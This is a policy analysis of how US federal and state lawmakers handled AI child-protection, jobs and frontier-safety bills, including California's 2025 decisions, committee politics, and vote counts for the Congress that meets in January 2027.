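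This is partly why Durbin, who retires in January, wants Congress to pass the defense bill in the session's closing days. The measure could still fail, because the Senate must adopt the amendment and the House and Senate negotiators who write the final text can drop it. It also concerns online platforms in general and would not set rules for companion chatbots. Until the text is final, supporters of preemption can try to add preemption to the same bill, as they did in 2025.

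### California's four decisions

States have acted on all three agendas. California is the most useful case because one governor decided on four major bills within about two weeks in autumn 2025, when Congress had set almost no rules.

| Bill | Agenda | Governor Newsom's decision | Main reason he gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety | Signed September 29 | It protects the public while letting the AI industry keep growing |
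| SB 243 | Child protection | Signed October 13 | Unregulated technology had already harmed young people |
| AB 1064 | Child protection | Vetoed October 13 | Its limits were so broad that they might ban minors from using chatbots altogether |
| SB 7 | Jobs | Vetoed October 13 | Its notice rules covered even harmless software and did not focus on misuse |

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm. No company can guarantee that a chatbot that composes a new answer each time will meet that test, so Newsom's fear that the bill would accidentally ban minors from using these products was reasonable. He wrote in his veto message that young people would grow up surrounded by AI and needed to learn to use it safely. Supporters of the bill could answer that a company unable to meet the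 test should not be selling companion chatbots to children.

In his veto of SB 7, Newsom agreed that automated decisions can hurt workers. But he thought the bill's restrictions on employers were too broad, and he first wanted to see how the state's new privacy rules on automated decisions worked.

Newsom's choices depended less on the agenda than on how much a bill restricted. He accepted rules that make companies disclose risks and follow their own protocols, and rejected limits on who could use AI and for what. Four decisions are a small sample, but others fit the pattern. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill, and then convened the experts whose report shaped the milder SB 53. On jobs, he vetoed SB 7 but in 2026 signed a narrower successor, SB 947. That year he also signed SB 951, on layoff notices, which legislators had already cut back.

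### Other states

Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety laws for frontier developers. On jobs, California has enacted two laws and Connecticut has begun requiring employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs. On children, California has enacted SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, and New York's law on them took effect in November 2025. These are minimum counts, and they probably understate child protection most, since Ambrose found nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026 and some of those are likely to have passed.

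State lawmakers coordinated on the safety laws. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, founded a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", in which Democratic state lawmakers share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. Axios reported in March that it had nine members from seven states. Those seven included all three states with a frontier safety law. Lawmakers already planning such a bill are the most likely to join, so the chat may have helped less than this overlap suggests. But it does make it harder for a company to tell different legislatures different things.

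Democrats control the legislature and governorship in all three states, so their laws are weak evidence of what a divided government could pass. Child protection laws have spread more widely across party lines. Utah, a Republican state, regulates mental health chatbots, and Florida's Republican leaders have been among the most vocal defenders of a state's right to protect children from AI.

### Five explanations for the difference

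**Child protection has victims whom lawmakers can meet.** When the Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched from the room, according to Senator Hawley's office. Medill (2026), the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that Hawley shared the families' accounts before the vote. Senator Blumenthal's office quotes him thanking the parents for their bravery. A senator who opposed the bill would have had to do so in front of them. Workers who lose jobs to AI are far more numerous, but most cannot show that AI was the cause. The safety agenda has no victims to present because the catastrophes it aims to prevent have not happened.

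Sympathy for bereaved parents probably explains why children's bills clear committees so easily, often with no votes against them, but not why the bills then fail. Bereaved parents have campaigned for KOSA for years, and the Senate voted 91 to 3 for it, but it is still not law. Lawmakers who want to pass something can still disagree about whether it should include a duty of care.

Child protection already had a coalition when companion chatbots became a public concern. Senators had first introduced KOSA in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Parents' groups and sponsors in both parties could add chatbots to bills about social media. State officials were organized too. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 chatbot companies demanding safeguards for children. The safety agenda has had less time to organize. Public First, the main network of campaign groups that favors strict rules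 for frontier developers, began only in December 2025.

The jobs agenda does not fit this explanation well, because labor unions are older and larger than any children's safety group. They helped pass workplace laws in California, where Democrats govern, but had much less influence in a Republican-controlled Congress. An existing coalition therefore seems to help only if the party in power listens to it.

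Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored both the GUARD Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act and introduced them within about a month of each other in the fall of 2025, but the bills went to different committees. The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously. The AI Risk Evaluation Act went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, and stayed there.

The sponsors were the same, so the committee or the subject must have made the difference. The subject seems to matter more. In August, Cruz's committee approved KOSA and his own CHATBOT Act, so it was willing to regulate technology companies to protect children when it was not ready to do so for safety. A different chair might still have scheduled the testing bill sooner.

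Another obstacle for jobs bills is that several committees share the subject. Hawley's layoff-reporting bill and Warner's Workforce Transparency Act both went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee, according to American Action Forum. Proposals to tax AI have to go through the committees that write tax law, so no single committee can approve the whole agenda.

**Cost.** Cost explains why a Republican Congress did not take up the largest jobs proposals, but almost nothing else. Sanders' wealth fund would take half the shares of some of the world's most valuable companies, and Casar's tax would fund a new federal jobs program. The PREPARE Act, however, would cost only about 16 cents per American over five years and has Republican sponsors, and Hawley's layoff reports would cost the government little more than the staff to publish them. Neither bill has moved. Most of the safety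 bills would also cost the government little.

**Industry opposition.** AI companies and their investors have spent most heavily on federal preemption, which would limit state laws under all three agendas. They have influenced how strict the rules are more than which agenda advances. The House passed a child protection package without the duty of care that platforms dislike, and New York and California passed safety laws that do not let officials block a model's release. In March, Axios described companies as increasingly comfortable living with the state laws. The companies are also divided, and Anthropic funds the side that wants binding rules.

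The president's position predicts each agenda's results better than any of these factors. Republicans held both chambers of Congress, so few bills could advance against his wishes. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which his wife had campaigned for, and Sacks called child safety "probably the most salient area" of the White House's program. When safety bills gained attention in September 2026, Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

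Even so, the president's support did not get the children's bills through the Senate. Nor does his opposition explain why the PREPARE Act stalled, since that bill fits his preference for "non-regulatory" help. The most likely reason the smaller jobs bills stalled is that nobody in power was in a hurry to pass them. Measured job losses are still small, the bills would mostly collect data, and few voters would notice a delay.

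### Is there room for more than one?

The most obvious way the agendas could hinder each other is by competing for floor time. A contested bill can take the Senate about a week if supporters need two cloture votes. By that rough estimate, one bill for each agenda would have used about 15 of the 33 shared working days left in late July.

None of the three agendas seems to have displaced the others. Senate leaders never scheduled a contested vote on a bill from any of them. In September, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican, said he did not expect a vote on AI, citing the lack of a solution and other legislative priorities. Earlier in the year, those priorities included the war with Iran and funding the government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). The House debated the KIDS Act for less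 than an hour before passing it, so dropping it would have freed almost no time for a safety bill.

Negotiators' attention is scarcer. Cruz was involved in the talks on children's bills, preemption and catastrophic risk, and his committee marked up the children's bills first. Trahan worked on both the KIDS Act and the FRONTIER Act. If Cruz had spent July on the safety draft, disagreements over it might have emerged sooner, though they might have been no easier to resolve.

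The more serious danger for the safety and jobs agendas is a trade in which Congress passes KOSA with a broad override of state AI laws that spares only those protecting children. Parents would gain a national duty of care, but California could lose its rules for frontier developers, and perhaps its limits on firing people by software, since the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025 covered automated decisions as well as AI models. Children's advocates would have little reason to fight the override, because their own laws would be safe.

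The White House framework and the executive order both make this kind of exception for children. The exception may reflect a sincere view that states should protect children, but it also takes the group that Congress finds hardest to refuse out of the opposition. So far the method has failed, because many Democrats will not vote for preemption even in a children's bill, and the House got its large majority only by leaving preemption out.

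### Did children's advocates save the state safety laws?

The agendas have also helped each other. The main example is the defeat of the ban in 2025, when Blackburn ended the deal by withdrawing from it over concerns about children and artists. California enacted SB 53 three months later.

Others can also claim credit for defeating the AI moratorium. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, attributes its defeat to Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and his allies, who were hostile to large technology companies in general. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Senate leaders to drop the moratorium, mainly to defend states' authority.

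It is still plausible that child protection decided the matter, because removing the ban required few Republican votes. Republicans held 53 seats. If all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove the ban, only four Republicans had to join them, and several already opposed it. Losing one senator who had agreed to a compromise could therefore change the result, and others could then follow without being blamed for it. Bannon's campaign may have made it easier for Blackburn to leave the compromise, so the two explanations are compatible.

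The help was largely unintended. Blackburn was not defending rules for frontier models, and no state had yet enacted any. The ban might not have prevented such rules, since a state could in principle have refused the money and kept its laws, as California might well have done. But smaller states would have found the money harder to refuse, and companies would have had a new argument in every legislature. If the exemption for children's laws had been cleaner, Blackburn might have kept to the deal, and the states that later regulated frontier models would have had to decide whether doing so was worth losing federal funds.

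## What will the Congress that meets in January 2027 take up first?

Any AI bill still pending in early January will lapse with the present Congress, so the new Democratic majorities can choose what to take up. Democrats argue that AI is developing fast enough to require action, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026). They disagree on where to begin. After the election, a party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

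### Where Democrats would start

Representative Trahan would begin with catastrophic risk, through her updated FRONTIER Act. She argues that the two parties are close to agreement on it and that the dangers are too urgent to leave until after the 2028 election. The next president will also inherit whatever system Congress builds, or fails to build, in the next two years.

The next item on her list is the federal office that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. She writes that oversight is "only as strong as the people and tools behind it." This item is tied to the FRONTIER Act because the office is part of the Commerce Department, which would also run the Act's system.

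Trahan's other proposals also cover jobs and liability. In October she proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Capitol Releases summarizes a program she published earlier in the year, which would require employers to disclose when AI drives a mass layoff and the government to track AI's effects on the workforce in real time. It would also pay the maintainers of open-source software and renew a law that lets companies warn each other of cyber threats without antitrust risk.

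According to Irwin and colleagues, progressives have converged on moratoriums and worker protections, and usually want to fund the protections with taxes like the one in Casar's bill. Their recent statements emphasize the moratoriums more. Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress for "immediate and bold action", including a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Reason reported in November that Casar has called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the new Congress. Two of the main sponsors of jobs bills are now pressing at least as hard for safety measures. A pause would serve both aims, because it would also delay systems that can replace more workers.

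Some on the left distrust this shift. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, ask why Congress should panic when the government could use laws it already has. They suspect AI companies support a slowdown because the companies are spending money so fast, not because they fear their own products. Jackson (2026), in *At Netroots Nation, Progressives Divided on AI*, found that progressive activists also disagree about whether to resist AI or build a "people's AI" outside Silicon Valley's control.

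A third group would start with what Irwin and colleagues call "low hanging fruit", the policies that most people already accept. Examples are a national version of the disclosure rules in California and New York, and limits on addictive features aimed at children. The argument is partly that voters will judge Democrats in 2028 on whether AI policy changed their daily lives, so passing a small law would help the party more than failing to pass a large one. The limits on addictive features do better by that test. Parents would notice if a chatbot stopped urging their child to keep talking, while few voters would notice a safety framework on a company's website.

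Trahan thinks disclosure is too small a first achievement. She writes that the requirements in her original bill once seemed the best Democrats could hope for under a Republican Congress, but she now calls them "table stakes."

Irwin and colleagues describe two more camps. Business-friendly Democrats favor milder versions of the progressive proposals, such as replacing a ban on building data centers with agreements that make the centers benefit their neighbors. The other camp has adopted the demands of AI safety organizations, including independent audits and tighter limits on chip exports.

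Members' records fit these camps loosely, and the camps differ more over what to do first than over which measures their members would vote for. Representative Foushee co-sponsored Casar's tax, the most progressive jobs bill in the House. She also leads a House Democratic commission on AI with Lieu and Gottheimer. Advocacy groups complained to party leader Hakeem Jeffries that the commission's leaders were too close to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). Senator Schatz has worked on all three agendas, with a children's chatbot bill, a draft tax on AI companies and a call for safety rules.

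The order still matters because a dispute over it can defeat a bill. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat undercut Obernolte and Trahan's draft when they released it in June, and described the party as split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

### What Republicans want

President Trump's first concern is staying ahead of China. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google's AI laboratory said they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump told reporters that "we can put up guardrails" but that critics were raising "things that won't happen" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). While in China, Trump also said that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control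 AI* by Kornbluh (2026), a critic of the administration. The only legislation the White House has requested in detail is its March framework, which would protect children and override many state laws.

Mike Johnson will lose the speakership, and with it the power to keep AI bills off the House floor. His view that companies should decide for themselves whether to slow down will matter mainly if Democrats need Republican votes to override a veto. Representative Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House science committee, holds a similar view. Babin (2026) argues in *Trump sees the China threat* that America's lead over China depends on smart policy, not government control.

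Senator Cruz wants light federal rules that would replace state rules. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations and renew them for up to a total of ten years. He makes exceptions for children, as his CHATBOT Act shows, and for some catastrophic risks. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, but like any senator, he will still be able to block requests for unanimous consent.

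Hawley is at the other end of the party. In a speech to the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025, he said that the government should inspect frontier systems and that only people should drive cars and trucks. The second demand goes further than any of his bills on layoffs, because it would keep a whole occupation for humans. Some people outside Congress share his hostility to AI companies. Gage counts "MAGA populists" as a separate faction from the "Tech Right", and Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, describes the backlash against AI as creating unlikely allies. But these critics may not support the same bill, since a populist who dislikes AI companies may also dislike the new federal agency that Sanders wants to oversee them.

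Other House Republicans have moved toward the safety agenda without adopting the Democrats' version. In *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, an essay for Transformer's series on 2028, Nathaniel Moran of Texas presents safety as a way to win the race with China. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Republicans can support a kill switch more easily than an audit because a company would use it only in an emergency.

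Hashim and Irwin also report fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own AI bill before January. If that happened, Democrats would start the new Congress by deciding whether to reopen a law that had just passed.

### The committees

Committee chairs decide which bills get a markup, and Democrats usually give each post to the committee's most senior Democrat who wants it. If they do so again, the chairs would probably be as follows.

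| Committee | Senior Democrat in line | AI subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell, Washington | Frontier models; the Kids Online Safety Act |
| Senate Judiciary | Sheldon Whitehouse, Rhode Island, after Durbin retires | The GUARD Act; lawsuits against AI companies |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Bernie Sanders, Vermont | Reports on layoffs and on the use of AI at work |
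| Senate Finance | Ron Wyden, Oregon | Taxes on AI and data centers |
| Senate Intelligence | Mark Warner, Virginia | Security agencies' plans for advanced AI |
| House Energy and Commerce | Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Children's online safety; much other technology policy |

The jobs agenda would gain most from these changes, because two committees it depends on would have chairs who have proposed some of its largest measures. The Senate's Democratic leaders are also sympathetic. The team Chuck Schumer announced on December 3 includes Schatz as the second-ranking Democrat, along with Warner, Sanders and Schiff, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus's *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). All four have sponsored or drafted major AI bills.

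Whitesides of California and Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, are starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran. Newsweek describes it as the first congressional caucus devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Whitesides wants "smart, targeted solutions" rather than inaction or a ban on AI. A caucus is a voluntary group, so it can draft bills and recruit sponsors but cannot approve a bill or issue a subpoena. It may be most useful for finding House Republicans who would vote for a safety bill.

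Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has proposed something much stronger, a bipartisan joint committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Congress created that committee in 1946 with nine members from each chamber, and no more than five of each nine could come from the same party. Unlike most joint committees, it could approve bills and send them to the floor. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear program, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

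A body like this could help the safety agenda. Its members could hear secret evidence, build up expertise over many years and write a single bill, work that is now split among several committees. But they could also become promoters of the industry they oversee. Critics came to see the atomic energy committee's members that way, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. AI companies have far more money to spend on elections than nuclear companies had. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving Congress, said of the AI industry's donations that he didn't think Congress would ever "bite the hand that feeds it".

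A new committee would also take work away from existing ones. If the Senate set up its own AI committee, Cantwell could lose jurisdiction over frontier models just as she gained the power to schedule bills about them, and Sanders might lose jurisdiction over AI's effects on work. Senators who objected could filibuster. Creating a permanent committee requires changing the Senate's standing rules, and ending a filibuster of a rules change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. For a temporary select committee, ending a filibuster would take the usual 60 votes. Congress could create a joint committee by a resolution of both chambers, without Trump's signature, but opponents in the Senate could still filibuster it.

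### Counting the votes

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including those of two independents who caucus with them. By December 2, they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races undecided, according to *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026). A recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana will settle those three races by mid-December.

In the House, a bill needs 218 votes to pass if every member votes, so Democrats could lose the votes of 41 of their 259 members and still pass it without Republicans. In the Senate, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster, or more if any Democrat defects. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, calculates that overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. The House number would fall to 28 if Democrats won all three undecided seats.

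Schumer's reelection as leader makes the Senate less likely to change the filibuster, because he defeated Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change it (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). Sarah Binder, who studies Congress at the Brookings Institution, doubts that Democrats will abolish the filibuster, because Trump could still veto their bills and a later Republican majority could also pass bills without facing one.

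The next table counts Republican senators who will serve in the new Congress, or whose bills suggest that they might support each agenda.

| Agenda | Known Republican supporters in the Senate | Four votes to end a filibuster? |
|---|---|---|
| Child protection | Hawley and Katie Britt of Alabama (GUARD Act); Curtis (SAFE KIDS Act); Cruz (CHATBOT Act) | Yes, if they can agree on one bill |
| Jobs | Hawley (layoff reports); two sponsors of the PREPARE Act | Three at most, all for bills that mainly collect information |
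| Safety | Hawley (testing bill); Cruz and Thune (unpublished draft) | Three, and they support very different bills |

Child protection is the only agenda with enough known Republican supporters to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and its actual support is much wider. Committees with many Republican members unanimously approved the GUARD Act and the Kids Online Safety Act this year. Child protection may even have enough support to override a veto. In 2024 the Kids Online Safety Act won 91 votes in the Senate, far above the 67 required. When the House passed the KIDS Act in June, at least about 50 Republicans must have voted for it, because there were too few Democrats to pass it without them. Some of those Republicans have since lost their seats, so the 31 Republican votes needed in the new House are likely but not certain. Trump has already signed one child-protection law, so Democrats may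 not need to override him.

On paper, the safety agenda is about one Republican senator short of 60 votes. The gap is larger in practice because the draft that Cruz and Thune negotiated would override state AI laws, and so would lose Democratic votes. If five Democrats refused to support it, the bill would need nine Republicans instead of four. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House. No safety bill has close to that many known Republican supporters in either chamber, so a law would probably need Trump's consent.

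But Binder thinks the number of Republican votes could rise quickly. Few senators are near the political center, she told Newsweek, so a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. With 12, it would have 68 votes in the Senate, one more than needed to override a veto. But the rewritten bill might be far from what Democrats wanted.

The largest jobs proposals, Casar's and Wyden's taxes, could avoid the filibuster if they qualify for budget reconciliation, the procedure that Republicans used in 2025. Democrats could then pass a tax on AI without the votes of five of their senators. But Trump could veto it, and Binder expects Democrats to use reconciliation as "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool."

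Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks that coalitions large enough to override Trump are now conceivable, especially for bills that return power from the president to Congress. Most AI bills would instead give the executive branch more power. The FRONTIER Act would let Trump's commerce secretary suspend a company's model, and Trump's FTC would enforce several of the children's bills. Some Democrats may therefore prefer to wait until 2029 rather than give his officials new powers, although Trahan argues that the risks may materialize before then.

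### Investigations and other business

Democrats will probably start their work on AI with hearings. Casey Burgat, who directs a legislative affairs program at George Washington University, expects investigations to be the majority's most immediate effect because he sees little room for bipartisan lawmaking. Committee chairs can demand documents without Trump's approval. Irwin and colleagues expect public investigations of the White House's relations with AI companies and of how those companies responded to recent hacking incidents. These hearings could help the safety agenda by revealing evidence that companies have so far redacted or reported late.

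Nuala O'Connor, an expert on technology governance, is more hopeful about legislation. She told Newsweek that both parties seem to support safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and incident reports, and that AI companies should prepare for them now. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also thinks the election could lead to a federal standard, but not that it could end the patchwork of state rules. These forecasts differ from Burgat's mainly on whether AI is an exception to the hostility between the parties. The committee votes on children's bills suggest that it can be, but Senate talks on catastrophic risk have stalled, which suggests that agreement in principle is not enough.

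Nominations could also affect AI policy. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center expects the Senate to consider few or none of Trump's nominees. The FRONTIER Act depends on a new under secretary of commerce, a rank that normally requires Senate confirmation. If Democrats blocked nearly all appointments, they could pass the act but leave its main office without a confirmed head.

AI must compete for time with Democrats' other promises. House Democrats are preparing an agenda for their first 100 days, as Curran (2026) reports in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*. Thorning expects the Senate to vote on overturning Trump administration rules on energy, health care, Medicaid and food assistance. Immigration is likely to take time as well. In February 2026, Senate Democrats refused to fund the Department of Homeland Security without new limits on immigration agents,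 and their voters will expect them to use their new majorities to impose those limits. Congress also has to fund the government every year.

A crowded schedule favors bills that need little debate, such as the children's bills and small jobs bills like the PREPARE Act. The new Sanders-led labor committee could approve the PREPARE Act quickly, unless Sanders considers it too modest. A pause on advanced AI would need weeks of floor time, and Trump would almost certainly veto it. Wallach expects Democrats to pass some popular bills that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after 2028.

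### What possible 2028 candidates have said

Possible presidential candidates have a reason to care which AI bills come up, because they would have to vote on or respond to them. Democrats disagree about whether to campaign against AI companies or to embrace the industry, beat China and win data center jobs, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025).

Several possible candidates have emphasized jobs. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona argues in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that the goal of any AI race should be economic opportunity for every American. In 2025 he proposed that AI companies pay for a fund to train workers and build infrastructure. Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary, argued in a July 2025 essay that the country was still underreacting to AI, particularly to its effects on work. Neither position requires a pause in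 AI development.

Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut, whom Schumer has added to his leadership team, has been more alarmed about severe risk. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated spying campaign, Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulation became a national priority at once. He is also an original cosponsor of the GUARD Act. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania asked his state's legislators in February 2026 to require age checks and parental consent for companion chatbots, while continuing to court data centers. Gavin Newsom has the longest record of any likely candidate, having signed laws on all three agendas and vetoed the stricter versions.

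Among Republicans, Vice President JD Vance has the most to lose from a fight over AI, because he would have to defend the administration's policy. In a February 2025 speech in Paris, he said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and promised policies favoring American workers. A few months later, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he worried about teenagers talking to chatbots that did not serve their interests. He doubted that the United States could pause AI development if China did not. Vance could therefore easily support a children's bill in 2027, and perhaps a jobs bill if it cost little, but on a mandatory pause he would have to choose between his stated position and the voters who want AI to slow down.
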